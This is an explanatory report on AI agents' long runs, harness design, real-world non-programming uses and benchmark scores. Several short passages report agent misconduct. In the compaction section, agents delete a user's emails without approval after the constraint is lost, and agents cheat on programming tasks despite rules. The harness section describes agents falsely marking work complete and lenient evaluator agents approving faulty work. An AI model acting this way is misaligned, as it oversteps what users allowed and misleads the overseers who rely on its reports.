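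Some work suits step-by-step calls better than scripts. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on ten services in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, and found that scripts used fewer tokens and less time at similar quality in most cases. Scripts did well where one lookup leads to many others, or where the task is mostly calculation. Separate calls sometimes did better on open-ended reading, such as gathering material from Wikipedia or Reddit, where each page changes what to look for next. On some tasks across three services, the script left out a condition that the agent making separate calls discovered as it worked.

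An agent can also combine the two, reading step by step and using code to discard what it doesn't need. Anthropic added this to Claude's web search in February 2026, so Claude now writes code to filter web pages before they reach its context window. Anthropic's *Aumentare la precisione e l'efficacia delle ricerche sul web* reports that filtering raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts that are deliberately hard to find online, from 45.3% to 61.6%, and reduced input tokens by 24% across two such tests. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the tasks were research questions that didn't ask for any programming. Willison (2026) took the release as more evidence that code execution is the "ultimate swiss army knife" for improving how language models work with data.

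The gains are much smaller for agents that can already run programs. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced the usual tools of Claude Code and Codex with a single tool for running code. Success rates changed by less than three percentage points, both on computation tasks and on repairs to existing software. The agents used for comparison already had a shell, so they could write a script whenever one was useful. Claude Code became 24.6% cheaper on the computation tasks than a version with a shell and tools for reading files. On software repairs it appeared to become more expensive, though that difference could be due to chance.

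## How agents keep working over long sequences

Most agent runs are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked after each message before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest runs were getting longer. The time that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that part of the increase came from users trusting the tool with more ambitious work.

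Runs of many hours depend on the harness as well as the model, because the context window fills up and mistakes accumulate.

### How long runs last

Johnston and colleagues added up the hours that each person's Codex agents worked in a day. The median total for OpenAI employees on 11 June 2026 was 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, possible only because they ran several agents at once. The totals include pauses of up to 30 minutes, such as waiting for a program to finish. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once in the week before 11 June, while 28.6% of users at OpenAI had five or more at some point.

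Single runs can also last most of a day. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed Claude Code agents as they built 11 features of a phone app overnight, one after another, in 14.6 hours. The model worked for 26% of that time, and the agents spent the rest waiting, for example for tests to finish. Another team of developers, rulestack (2026), in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, logged a single prompt that ran for 23 hours.

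The longest of these runs took 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. A team of Claude agents rewrote the proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. All three runs produced software or mathematics, where tests or a proof checker can catch many mistakes.

### How errors add up

If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 steps in a run are right is only 37%. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, the chance that no error remains at the end of the run rises to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 90%.

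| Steps | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

Repairing nine in ten errors therefore lets an agent take ten times as many steps at the same risk.

Real runs don't quite fit the calculation's two assumptions, that steps succeed or fail independently and that any unrepaired error ruins the result. Some errors do no harm, such as a badly worded search that still finds the right file. Errors also cluster, because one misunderstanding can spoil many steps. If the error rate were still 1% but steps failed in blocks of ten, 90% of 100-step runs would contain no errors. The error rate can also rise during a run, for instance after the agent loses track of an instruction.

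Success seems to fall more slowly with task length than it would if each step had the same independent chance of failure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that in October, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling the length had doubled the number of independent steps, the success rate would have fallen from 46% to about 21%. This is only a rough comparison because the longer tasks may differ in other ways.

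### A written plan

Suppose the consultant with the 200 receipts now gives the agent 3,000 receipts from five years and asks for a workbook for each tax year. She also tells it not to move or rename the original files, because her accountant's records link to them.

The agent can begin by writing a plan to a file: sort the receipts by year, extract the amounts, compare them with the bank statements, then build and check each workbook. It then works through one year at a time, ticking off each when it is done. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of advice from Anthropic, describes how agents can otherwise try to do too much at once and run out of context halfway, leaving unfinished work with no notes on how to continue it.

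A plan can also stop an agent from doing too little. In March 2026 an Anthropic engineer described a harness in which a planner agent expanded a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games into a specification with 16 features. Without the planner, the building agent started work straight away and produced a program with fewer features.

But a mistake in the plan affects everything that follows. If the consultant's tax year starts in April and the plan says January, all five workbooks will be wrong, even if the agent follows the plan perfectly. The engineer at Anthropic worried about this and told the planner to specify what to deliver and leave most technical details to the builder.

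### Notes and intermediate results

An agent can keep other files besides the plan. For the receipts, it might save a table of the amounts extracted so far, a list of the receipts it couldn't read, and the scripts it wrote. These files remain available when the context window fills, and reading back a few lines takes far fewer tokens than keeping everything in context. A new agent can also use them to take over the job.

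Notes cause trouble when they are wrong or out of date. If the progress file marks 2023 as done but the agent never went back to 40 unreadable receipts from that year, it will probably skip them in later sessions. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* lists two such failures. Agents mark parts of a job as complete without testing them properly, or they see progress from earlier sessions and declare the whole job finished.

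Agents can also carry notes from one job to the next. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through past sessions and stored notes, looks for recurring mistakes and preferences, and reorganises the notes. Users can choose to review the changes first. Harvey, a company that uses Claude agents for legal work, reported that completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate, but a sixfold rise is only possible from a rate below 17%.

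### Summaries that replace old history

Codex and other harnesses usually shorten a long conversation by having the model write a summary and continuing from that, which developers call *compaction*. Harnesses usually do this when the context window is 90 to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that do it much earlier, because models use information less reliably as the text grows.

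*RECAP* (2026) prints one such instruction in full. Under this instruction, the model must write a hand-off summary for another agent, covering progress, key decisions, constraints, next steps and any data needed to continue. The harness then builds a new context from the user's original request, the summary and the most recent step.

A summary can lose a constraint that the user gave at the start. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a scripted message telling it to continue, without approving any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails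 in 2 of those 25, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

The model in that test, gpt-oss-120b, dates from 2025, and some newer models do better. Salle and colleagues gave three of them long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The instructions for summaries told them to include constraints, but on average a summary by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 of the three rules, one by GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, and one by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. The losses build up because the model writes each summary from the last one and nothing restores a lost rule. Across the models, about one rule was missing after the first summary and nearly two after the tenth.

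More frequent compaction made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could recover their progress from files, but not the rules, which existed only in the conversation. A test that scores only the finished work can miss that the rules were lost. The lost rules don't explain why agents started to cheat, though, because in these runs the cheating began before the first summary.

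Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real programming sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a summary. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A summary would thus be much less likely to lose the consultant's request for five workbooks than her request not to touch the original files.

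Wang and colleagues found a much lower rate, with only 17% of constraints surviving on average. They mostly used smaller models and usually placed a single instruction before about 100,000 tokens of other material. Their figure is probably too low for current commercial agents, but it shows how easily a summary can lose an instruction that the user gives only once.

Summaries can also introduce errors. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to reply to a friend with the film titles the friend requested. The summary records the next step as sending the list of films, so the agent sends every title it found, including ones the friend didn't ask for. The paper surveyed 29 summarising prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most include instructions to list decisions and next steps, so the model can write down a step the user never requested.

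A third problem is that a summary may compress the newest work as heavily as the oldest. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that agents then use extra time and tokens rediscovering what they had just learned. Some harnesses reduce this problem by keeping the last few steps word for word.

The best-tested remedy for lost constraints is to store them separately. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts constraints from the conversation and adds them to every summary, and over 90% survived. Developers can also train models to summarise better. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes summary writing in an agent's training and reports that task success depends on the quality of the summaries.

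Saving the full history to a file didn't raise scores in the tests by Salle and colleagues, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it on one benchmark. One likely reason is that an agent won't search the old history for a rule if nothing in the summary suggests that the rule exists.

### Skills

A *skill* is a stored set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In Codex, it is a folder containing a file of instructions with a name and a short description. The consultant could write one with her accountant's expense categories, directions for converting foreign currencies and a rule against renaming the originals. She would not have to repeat these instructions next year, and the agent could reload the file after a summary.

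Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. At OpenAI, the share was 96.2%. These figures don't measure whether skills improve the work.

A mistake in a skill recurs every time an agent uses that skill. If the tax rules change and nobody updates the consultant's file, each new report will follow the old rules. A vague description of a skill can also lead the agent to load the wrong one, or none.

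### Other agents

A lead agent can give parts of a job to other agents, called *sub-agents*, each with its own context window. For example, five sub-agents could each process one year of receipts. The lead agent would then read five short reports instead of thousands of receipts, and the work would finish sooner. In Anthropic's version, sub-agents work at the same time on shared files, and each can have its own model, instructions and tools.

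A sub-agent may have only the information the lead agent passes on. If the lead agent leaves out the consultant's rule about the original files, five agents may break it at once. They may also overwrite each other's work or make inconsistent choices, such as filing airport taxis under "travel" in one workbook and "local transport" in another. Fu and colleagues say that keeping shared information consistent among agents is an open problem. Sub-agents can also use most of a run's tokens. In the 23-hour run that rulestack logged, 22 long-lived sub-agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens.

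The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem coordinated through a shared plan. They used a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, according to DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University. Anthropic adds that each theorem had a description in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse it.

The finished proof involved 29,500 intermediate theorems. If nobody had checked them and each had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would have been only about 5%. But Lean checked the proof and would have rejected any invalid step. Most office work has no comparable check. For example, no program can decide for certain whether a taxi ride was a business expense.

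The run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* lists Claude Fable 5.1, a roughly comparable public model, at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the output alone would have cost about $300,000.

### Checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which an agent can resume after a crash. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept the harness, the sandbox and the record of the session in one place, so a failure there lost the whole session. A later design stores the record separately, as a log of every event. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. If the sandbox fails, Claude receives an error message and can try again in a new sandbox.

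The log also keeps details that a summary leaves out, but it cannot reverse side effects. If the agent emails a hotel for a missing invoice and the harness crashes before logging the email, the agent may send it again when it resumes. The log also cannot restore files that the agent has overwritten. That requires saved copies, so the agent that built the game maker had git, a program that stores earlier versions of files.

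### Deciding when to stop

A model that decides when a task is finished may stop too early. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Summaries didn't fully solve the problem, so the harness cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a hand-off file. The next model used, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped wrapping up early, which made the fresh starts unnecessary. Agents also tended to stop early in one of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, where the harness prompted them to take the next step whenever they stopped.

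A written definition of "done" gives the agent a firmer goal. In the harness for the game maker, the builder and a separate evaluator agreed on one before each stage. The level editor stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the program as a user would and sent back a list of faults.

An agent working alone on the same request produced a game whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The full harness had a planner as well as an evaluator, so this single comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. With a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer found that the evaluator was worth its cost only on tasks that the builder couldn't do reliably alone.

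Evaluators can be too lenient. Early versions of this one found real faults, then rated them as minor and approved the work, so the engineer at Anthropic had to rewrite its instructions several times. In a later run, which took about four hours and cost $124, the agents built a program for composing music. The evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything, but it couldn't judge the music because Claude cannot hear.

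Anthropic now offers a similar check as a product feature. The user lists criteria, and a separate grader checks the result against them without seeing the agent's reasoning. In the company's own tests, this raised success rates by up to ten percentage points. But the grader checks only what the user thought to include. If the consultant's criteria cover only the totals, the agent could rename all 3,000 originals and still pass.

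A run also needs a limit on steps, time or money in case the work never passes. The slide-editing agent, for example, was still waiting for approval at step 300. OpenAI has been testing a Codex mode with no fixed end point. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), summarising a Wired report, the agent would create follow-up tasks for itself and keep working until someone puts it "to sleep".

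## What non-programming work people hand to these agents

The code for the consultant's expense report did several kinds of work, including setting aside duplicate files and building a workbook. People in very different professions need the same kinds of work. For example, a lawyer with a folder of contracts and a biologist with a folder of gene sequences may both need a script that extracts one passage from each file.

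Most of the documented cases come from journalists, enthusiasts and the companies that sell the agents. These cases are good evidence of what people have tried, but weaker evidence of how such work usually turns out.

### Files and records

The simplest job for code is moving, copying or renaming files without changing their contents. A script can rename 2,000 photographs by date as easily as 20. Anthropic advertised Cowork with jobs like this, and the Tech Brew reporter had it save a month of receipts to one folder. It is hard to tell how common such requests are, because the task list Johnston and colleagues used to sort Codex requests has labels for PDFs, spreadsheets and calendar appointments, but none for tidying a folder.

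Extracting and reconciling records also requires an agent to read the files. In January 2026, Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding* described how a journalist with no coding experience gave Claude Code bank statements and invoices and got back a first draft of a tax filing. The journalist wrote that it "got everything right" but didn't explain how they had checked.

As with the consultant's receipts, a script can match the invoices to the deposits. An invoice without a deposit is harder to resolve, because the client may not have paid or may have paid into another account, and the files may not show which.

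### Analysis and documents

In data analysis, the code calculates results that are not in any of the files. Scientists were among the early users. When Anthropic announced a partnership with the Allen Institute, a nonprofit bioscience organisation, Fortune (2026) reported that many researchers were already using Claude Code.

According to Anthropic, the Cheeseman Lab uses Claude to help interpret large gene-knockout experiments, in which scientists remove genes from cells and see what breaks. The team behind Biomni, a research agent with hundreds of tools, found that Claude approached the diagnosis of rare diseases very differently from a clinician. They interviewed an expert, wrote down the expert's method step by step and gave it to Claude, which then did well. Choosing the analysis was apparently harder for the agent than running it. Anthropic chose both examples to promote its own product.

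According to OpenAI, office workers who use Codex mostly make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts, and their fastest-growing uses are data analysis, research and document creation. A slide deck is a package of structured text and images, so a script can build one without opening PowerPoint. The script can draw a chart from a table or apply the same layout to 40 slides.

Code does much more of the work in some documents than in others. A script may write hundreds of formulas in a budget workbook, but in a memo the model writes the words and the code only saves them in the right format. The Transformer journalist used Claude Code for both kinds of work, having it reformat spreadsheets, produce research reports and help write the article about itself.

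### A search through 1.9 billion protein clusters

Code can also search collections far too large for a person to read. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to defend against viruses.

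For each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why they wanted agents to search DNA. An ordinary program sorts DNA by features its programmers chose beforehand, so it misses anything odd outside those features. A human expert would notice the oddity but can't look through as much DNA as a program can.

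One agent made the discovery by reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, where it noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, checked them against known systems and looked for earlier research on them. The model would probably have missed the pattern if a script like the one for the travel budgets had returned only summary figures.

The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system from which scientists developed a widely used gene-editing method. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not yet shown that the enzyme was active, and they did not know what the system does.

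Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the finding was new. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, Hunt (2026) reported in the CNN article *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times.

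Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists". Yoon and colleagues point to the session transcripts, in which Claude picks out the repeats from the DNA itself. The transcripts are good evidence of how the agent noticed the pattern, but they don't establish why the scientists chose these enzymes. The paper says they chose reverse transcriptases because the enzymes are widespread and much of biotechnology depends on them.

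An agent's freedom to improvise can be a drawback when a search only needs to retrieve known records. In a post for Anthropic, Luebbert describes asking several agents to collect genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database that virologists use to develop diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough until her team gave them a fixed retrieval program to call.

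### Old ciphers

Codebreaking is a search too, but through possible keys rather than records. A program can pick a key, decode the text with it and score how closely the result resembles French. It then changes the key slightly and tries again, many thousands of times.

In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The model took six hours to decode it.

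Church had only a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The model transcribed the marks and broke the code, two jobs that different specialists usually do. Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, but spent several evenings going over the solution. He then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it.

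Tomokiyo told AFP that people had used AI to solve most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. He was excited by the solutions but had mixed feelings about how easy they seemed, and a fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." He expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is less related material to work from.

The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, lists four features of historical problems that suit these models. Experts have already identified the problem, the sources are available digitally, and custom code would help solve it. Most importantly, someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed answer. The 1809 letter fits well because a wrong key is very unlikely to turn two dozen lines of symbols into a sensible account of troop positions.

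Solutions to shorter ciphers are harder to check. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The first reader to comment posted a link to a refutation. The cipher is only two lines long, and more than one key can turn so little text into readable words.

### Simulations and other people's software

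A simulation uses code to predict how something will behave before anyone builds or tries it. An agent can run one, look at the result and decide what to change for the next run, as in the scientific campaigns on large computers mentioned earlier.

Protein design is closely related, because the designer has to predict how a molecule will behave before a laboratory makes it. Claude designed a set of proteins meant to attach to particular targets, and Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, tested them. Adaptyv and Anthropic published the designs and the results. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* that Claude may narrow thousands of possibilities to a few promising ones much faster than researchers could by hand. A laboratory still has to test whether those few work.

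Finally, an agent can operate software that other people wrote. The Transformer journalist asked Claude Code to book theatre tickets. It checked the journalist's calendar, looked through the theatre's website and picked a date with good availability. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* describes agents that fill out expense reports, sort email and make hair appointments for its reporter, who knew little code beyond some early-2000s HTML, the language of web pages. The agents also report parcel thefts from the lobby of an apartment building, which happen often enough that automating the reports saves time.

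Such a job mainly produces a change in the outside world, such as a reserved seat or a filed complaint. The agent may also write very little code. Claude Code used a browser extension to book the tickets, so it may have spent more of the job clicking through web pages than writing code.

### What Claude Code users do

Individual cases can't show how often people hand over each kind of work. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a larger study, though each company studied its own product. In both studies, a language model read the conversations and sorted them into categories so that researchers did not have to read users' private messages.

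Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work. Fixing code became much less common, while the combined share of sessions for writing documents and analysing data roughly doubled.

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
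|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | About 10% | About 20% |

In this study, "operating software" means technical work such as installing, configuring and monitoring systems, not tasks such as booking theatre tickets. Over the whole period, 56% of sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code or for coordinating other agents, and 13% were for documents or data analysis.

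These figures are shares of sessions, so part of the shift may come from the fall in repairs. If newer models make fewer mistakes, people need fewer sessions to fix code, and all other work makes up a larger share even if nobody writes more documents.

Each session received only one label. If someone analysed sales figures and then fixed the script that produced them, the session counted as one or the other. Anthropic compared the labels with automatic records of each session and found that more than 90% of those labelled as creating or changing code had changed some. This supports the coding labels, but it is weaker evidence that the model could recognise data analysis.

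The study left out automated runs and sessions that went through other companies' programs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. It covered Claude Code but not Cowork, which Anthropic launched halfway through the study period. Some people probably used Cowork to write documents instead, so document writing may have made up a larger share of work across the two products than the study found.

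The model also inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance. Management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest among those outside software. However, a user's occupation is a poor guide to the task. If a lawyer writes a script that flags missing clauses in contracts, the study counts the session under law, even though most of the work may be programming.

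### What Codex users do

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports much larger growth. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among people with individual accounts and 189-fold among those with organisational accounts. Within OpenAI, where many non-developers already used it, the number grew 12-fold.

These numbers started very low. Fewer than 1% of individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days before the study's June cut-off had used Codex at all. In organisations, the share was 17.3%.

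The method may also exaggerate the growth. Johnston and colleagues classed people as developers or non-developers by their most common type of request in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, then counted how many had been active in earlier months. Someone who tried Codex in August 2025 and soon gave it up would have no recent requests to classify. If the researchers left such people out, the starting count was too low. The developer figures have the same problem, but it would inflate growth more among non-developers if they were more likely to give up.

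The study also groups users into detailed categories by the kind of work they do. Combining those categories gives the totals below. They add up to less than 100% because the study omits the rarest categories and rounds the others.

| Type of Codex user | Organisational accounts | Individual accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 68% | 59% |
| Knowledge workers | 26% | 30% |
| Personal users | 4% | 8% |

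OpenAI's announcement of 2 June put knowledge workers at only about 20% of more than five million weekly users, or about a million people. The two sources may have counted over different periods or defined the group differently. In the more detailed breakdown, the largest group of non-developers with individual accounts was students and academics, at 7%. Finance and accounting made up about 1% and legal work 0.6%, although accounts and contracts are common examples of what these agents can handle.

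Software work made up the largest share of requests in every group of users. A model classified each request by the result the user wanted, so a request for a sales report counted as a document even if Codex wrote a program to produce it. Non-developers also ask for programs. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. The number of non-developers using Codex has therefore probably grown faster than the amount of non-programming work.

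Within a profession, a few people can account for much of the use. At companies outside OpenAI where it had good data on job titles, Codex generated only 1.9% of the average legal user's output tokens, and ChatGPT generated the rest. For all legal users combined, Codex's share was 17.6%, because those who used it used it heavily.

OpenAI's own lawyers hardly used Codex in January 2026, but by June the average lawyer produced more than 85% of their output tokens with it. OpenAI had run training sessions in the meantime, and its staff have no usage limits. Non-technical staff can switch within months under such favourable conditions, but few other employers could match them.

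### The size of the tasks

Johnston and colleagues also estimated how much work people were handing over. They randomly sampled 0.1% of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data. A small model, gpt-5-mini, estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users sent at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request of more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

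People were more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour of work in the first message of a conversation as in the fourth. They seem to hand over the main job at the start and then ask for smaller changes.

OpenAI advises treating the time thresholds as "directional rather than exact". The researchers tested the model's estimates on 1,000 programming-contest problems and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. That is weak evidence of how well the model can judge the time needed for a market report. The figures also include programming requests, so they don't measure the growth of office work separately. Because a single long request is enough to count, someone who sends more requests in a month is more likely to pass the threshold even if their typical request is no larger.

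Axios reported these hours as time saved, but the model estimated only how long a person would need to do the work. The time actually saved also depends on whether the agent succeeds and how long the user spends checking the result.

The mix of tasks also depends on the product. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a browser agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. People used it for shopping, travel, learning and career tasks as well as office work. Codex began as a tool for developers, and most of its users are still developers, so its records probably understate how varied the demand for agents is.

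## How well agents do non-programming work in tests

Open-ended work is harder to mark than a maths question, which a computer can check against one right answer. Two accountants preparing an expense report from the same receipts might build different workbooks, and a client could accept either. Tests of open-ended work therefore need another way to decide whether a result is good enough, and the method strongly affects the scores.

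### Ways to grade open-ended work

In one method, a person compares the agent's product with a professional's and judges whether it is at least as good. For the consultant's 200 receipts, an evaluator would compare the agent's workbook with a bookkeeper's. This catches faults that nobody thought to list, such as a confusing layout, but it can miss less obvious ones, because few evaluators would check 187 amounts against the receipts.

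A *rubric* is a list of criteria that an evaluator checks, such as "the total is correct" or "each foreign bill uses the exchange rate for its date". It allows partial credit but covers only what its writer thought to include. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried detailed rubrics on freelance projects and found them often insufficient, especially for design. A product could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards.

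A test can also check the final state of a system. If the agent had to enter the expenses in accounting software, a script could check that the software now holds 187 entries with the right amounts. The check is easy to run and doesn't rely on the agent's report of what it did. But a script can't judge whether a memo is clear, and it misses side effects that nobody wrote a check for.

Different scoring methods can give different results for the same work. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, has both a rubric score and an *Elo rating*, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons. In the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon have almost the same rubric score, 61.2% and 61.8%, but their Elo ratings are 1800 and 1611. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus would win about three in four comparisons with Gemini. The gap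 may reflect real quality that the rubric didn't measure, or just a preference for polish.

AI judges could save some of the time and money that human grading takes, but they can be too lenient. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped create the Remote Labor Index, built a judge that opens both products in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on four older models, then tried it on two new ones. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help someone choose between models but not estimate how much work they can do.

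A bathroom redesign by GPT-5.5 shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed and had no surface detail. A judge would have to open the 3D file to see these flaws. HRD America's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports a similar concern from Udari Madhushani Sehwag, one of the index's researchers, that polished images also sway human judgement.

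### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the product the freelancer delivered.

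The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, video, product design, sound and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The index excludes jobs that require a team, contact with the client or physical work, and products that evaluators couldn't inspect in a web browser. An agent could therefore do well on the index and still be bad at tutoring or managing a project.

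Three evaluators compare each product with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share that passes is the *automation rate*. Evaluators spent 11.4 minutes per judgement on average and agreed 94.4% of the time. Chance alone would produce similar agreement, because nearly every product failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of products at random would agree about 95% of the time.

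Manus, the best agent in October 2025, succeeded on six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. These were mostly cheap projects, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of products, missing parts in 36%, corrupted or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some products had more than one of these problems. Some videos were far too short, including one that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes included sound editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

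Scores have risen quickly since then.

| When published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, in Cowork | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
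| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Claude Fable 5.2's score corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects, up from six for the best agent 13 months earlier. Anthropic reported the November figures when it was launching Fable 5.2. Its table shows the other models at their highest available effort setting and Fable 5.2 only at "high", so a higher effort setting doesn't explain the lead.

Many failed attempts are now closer to acceptable work. One client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept it.

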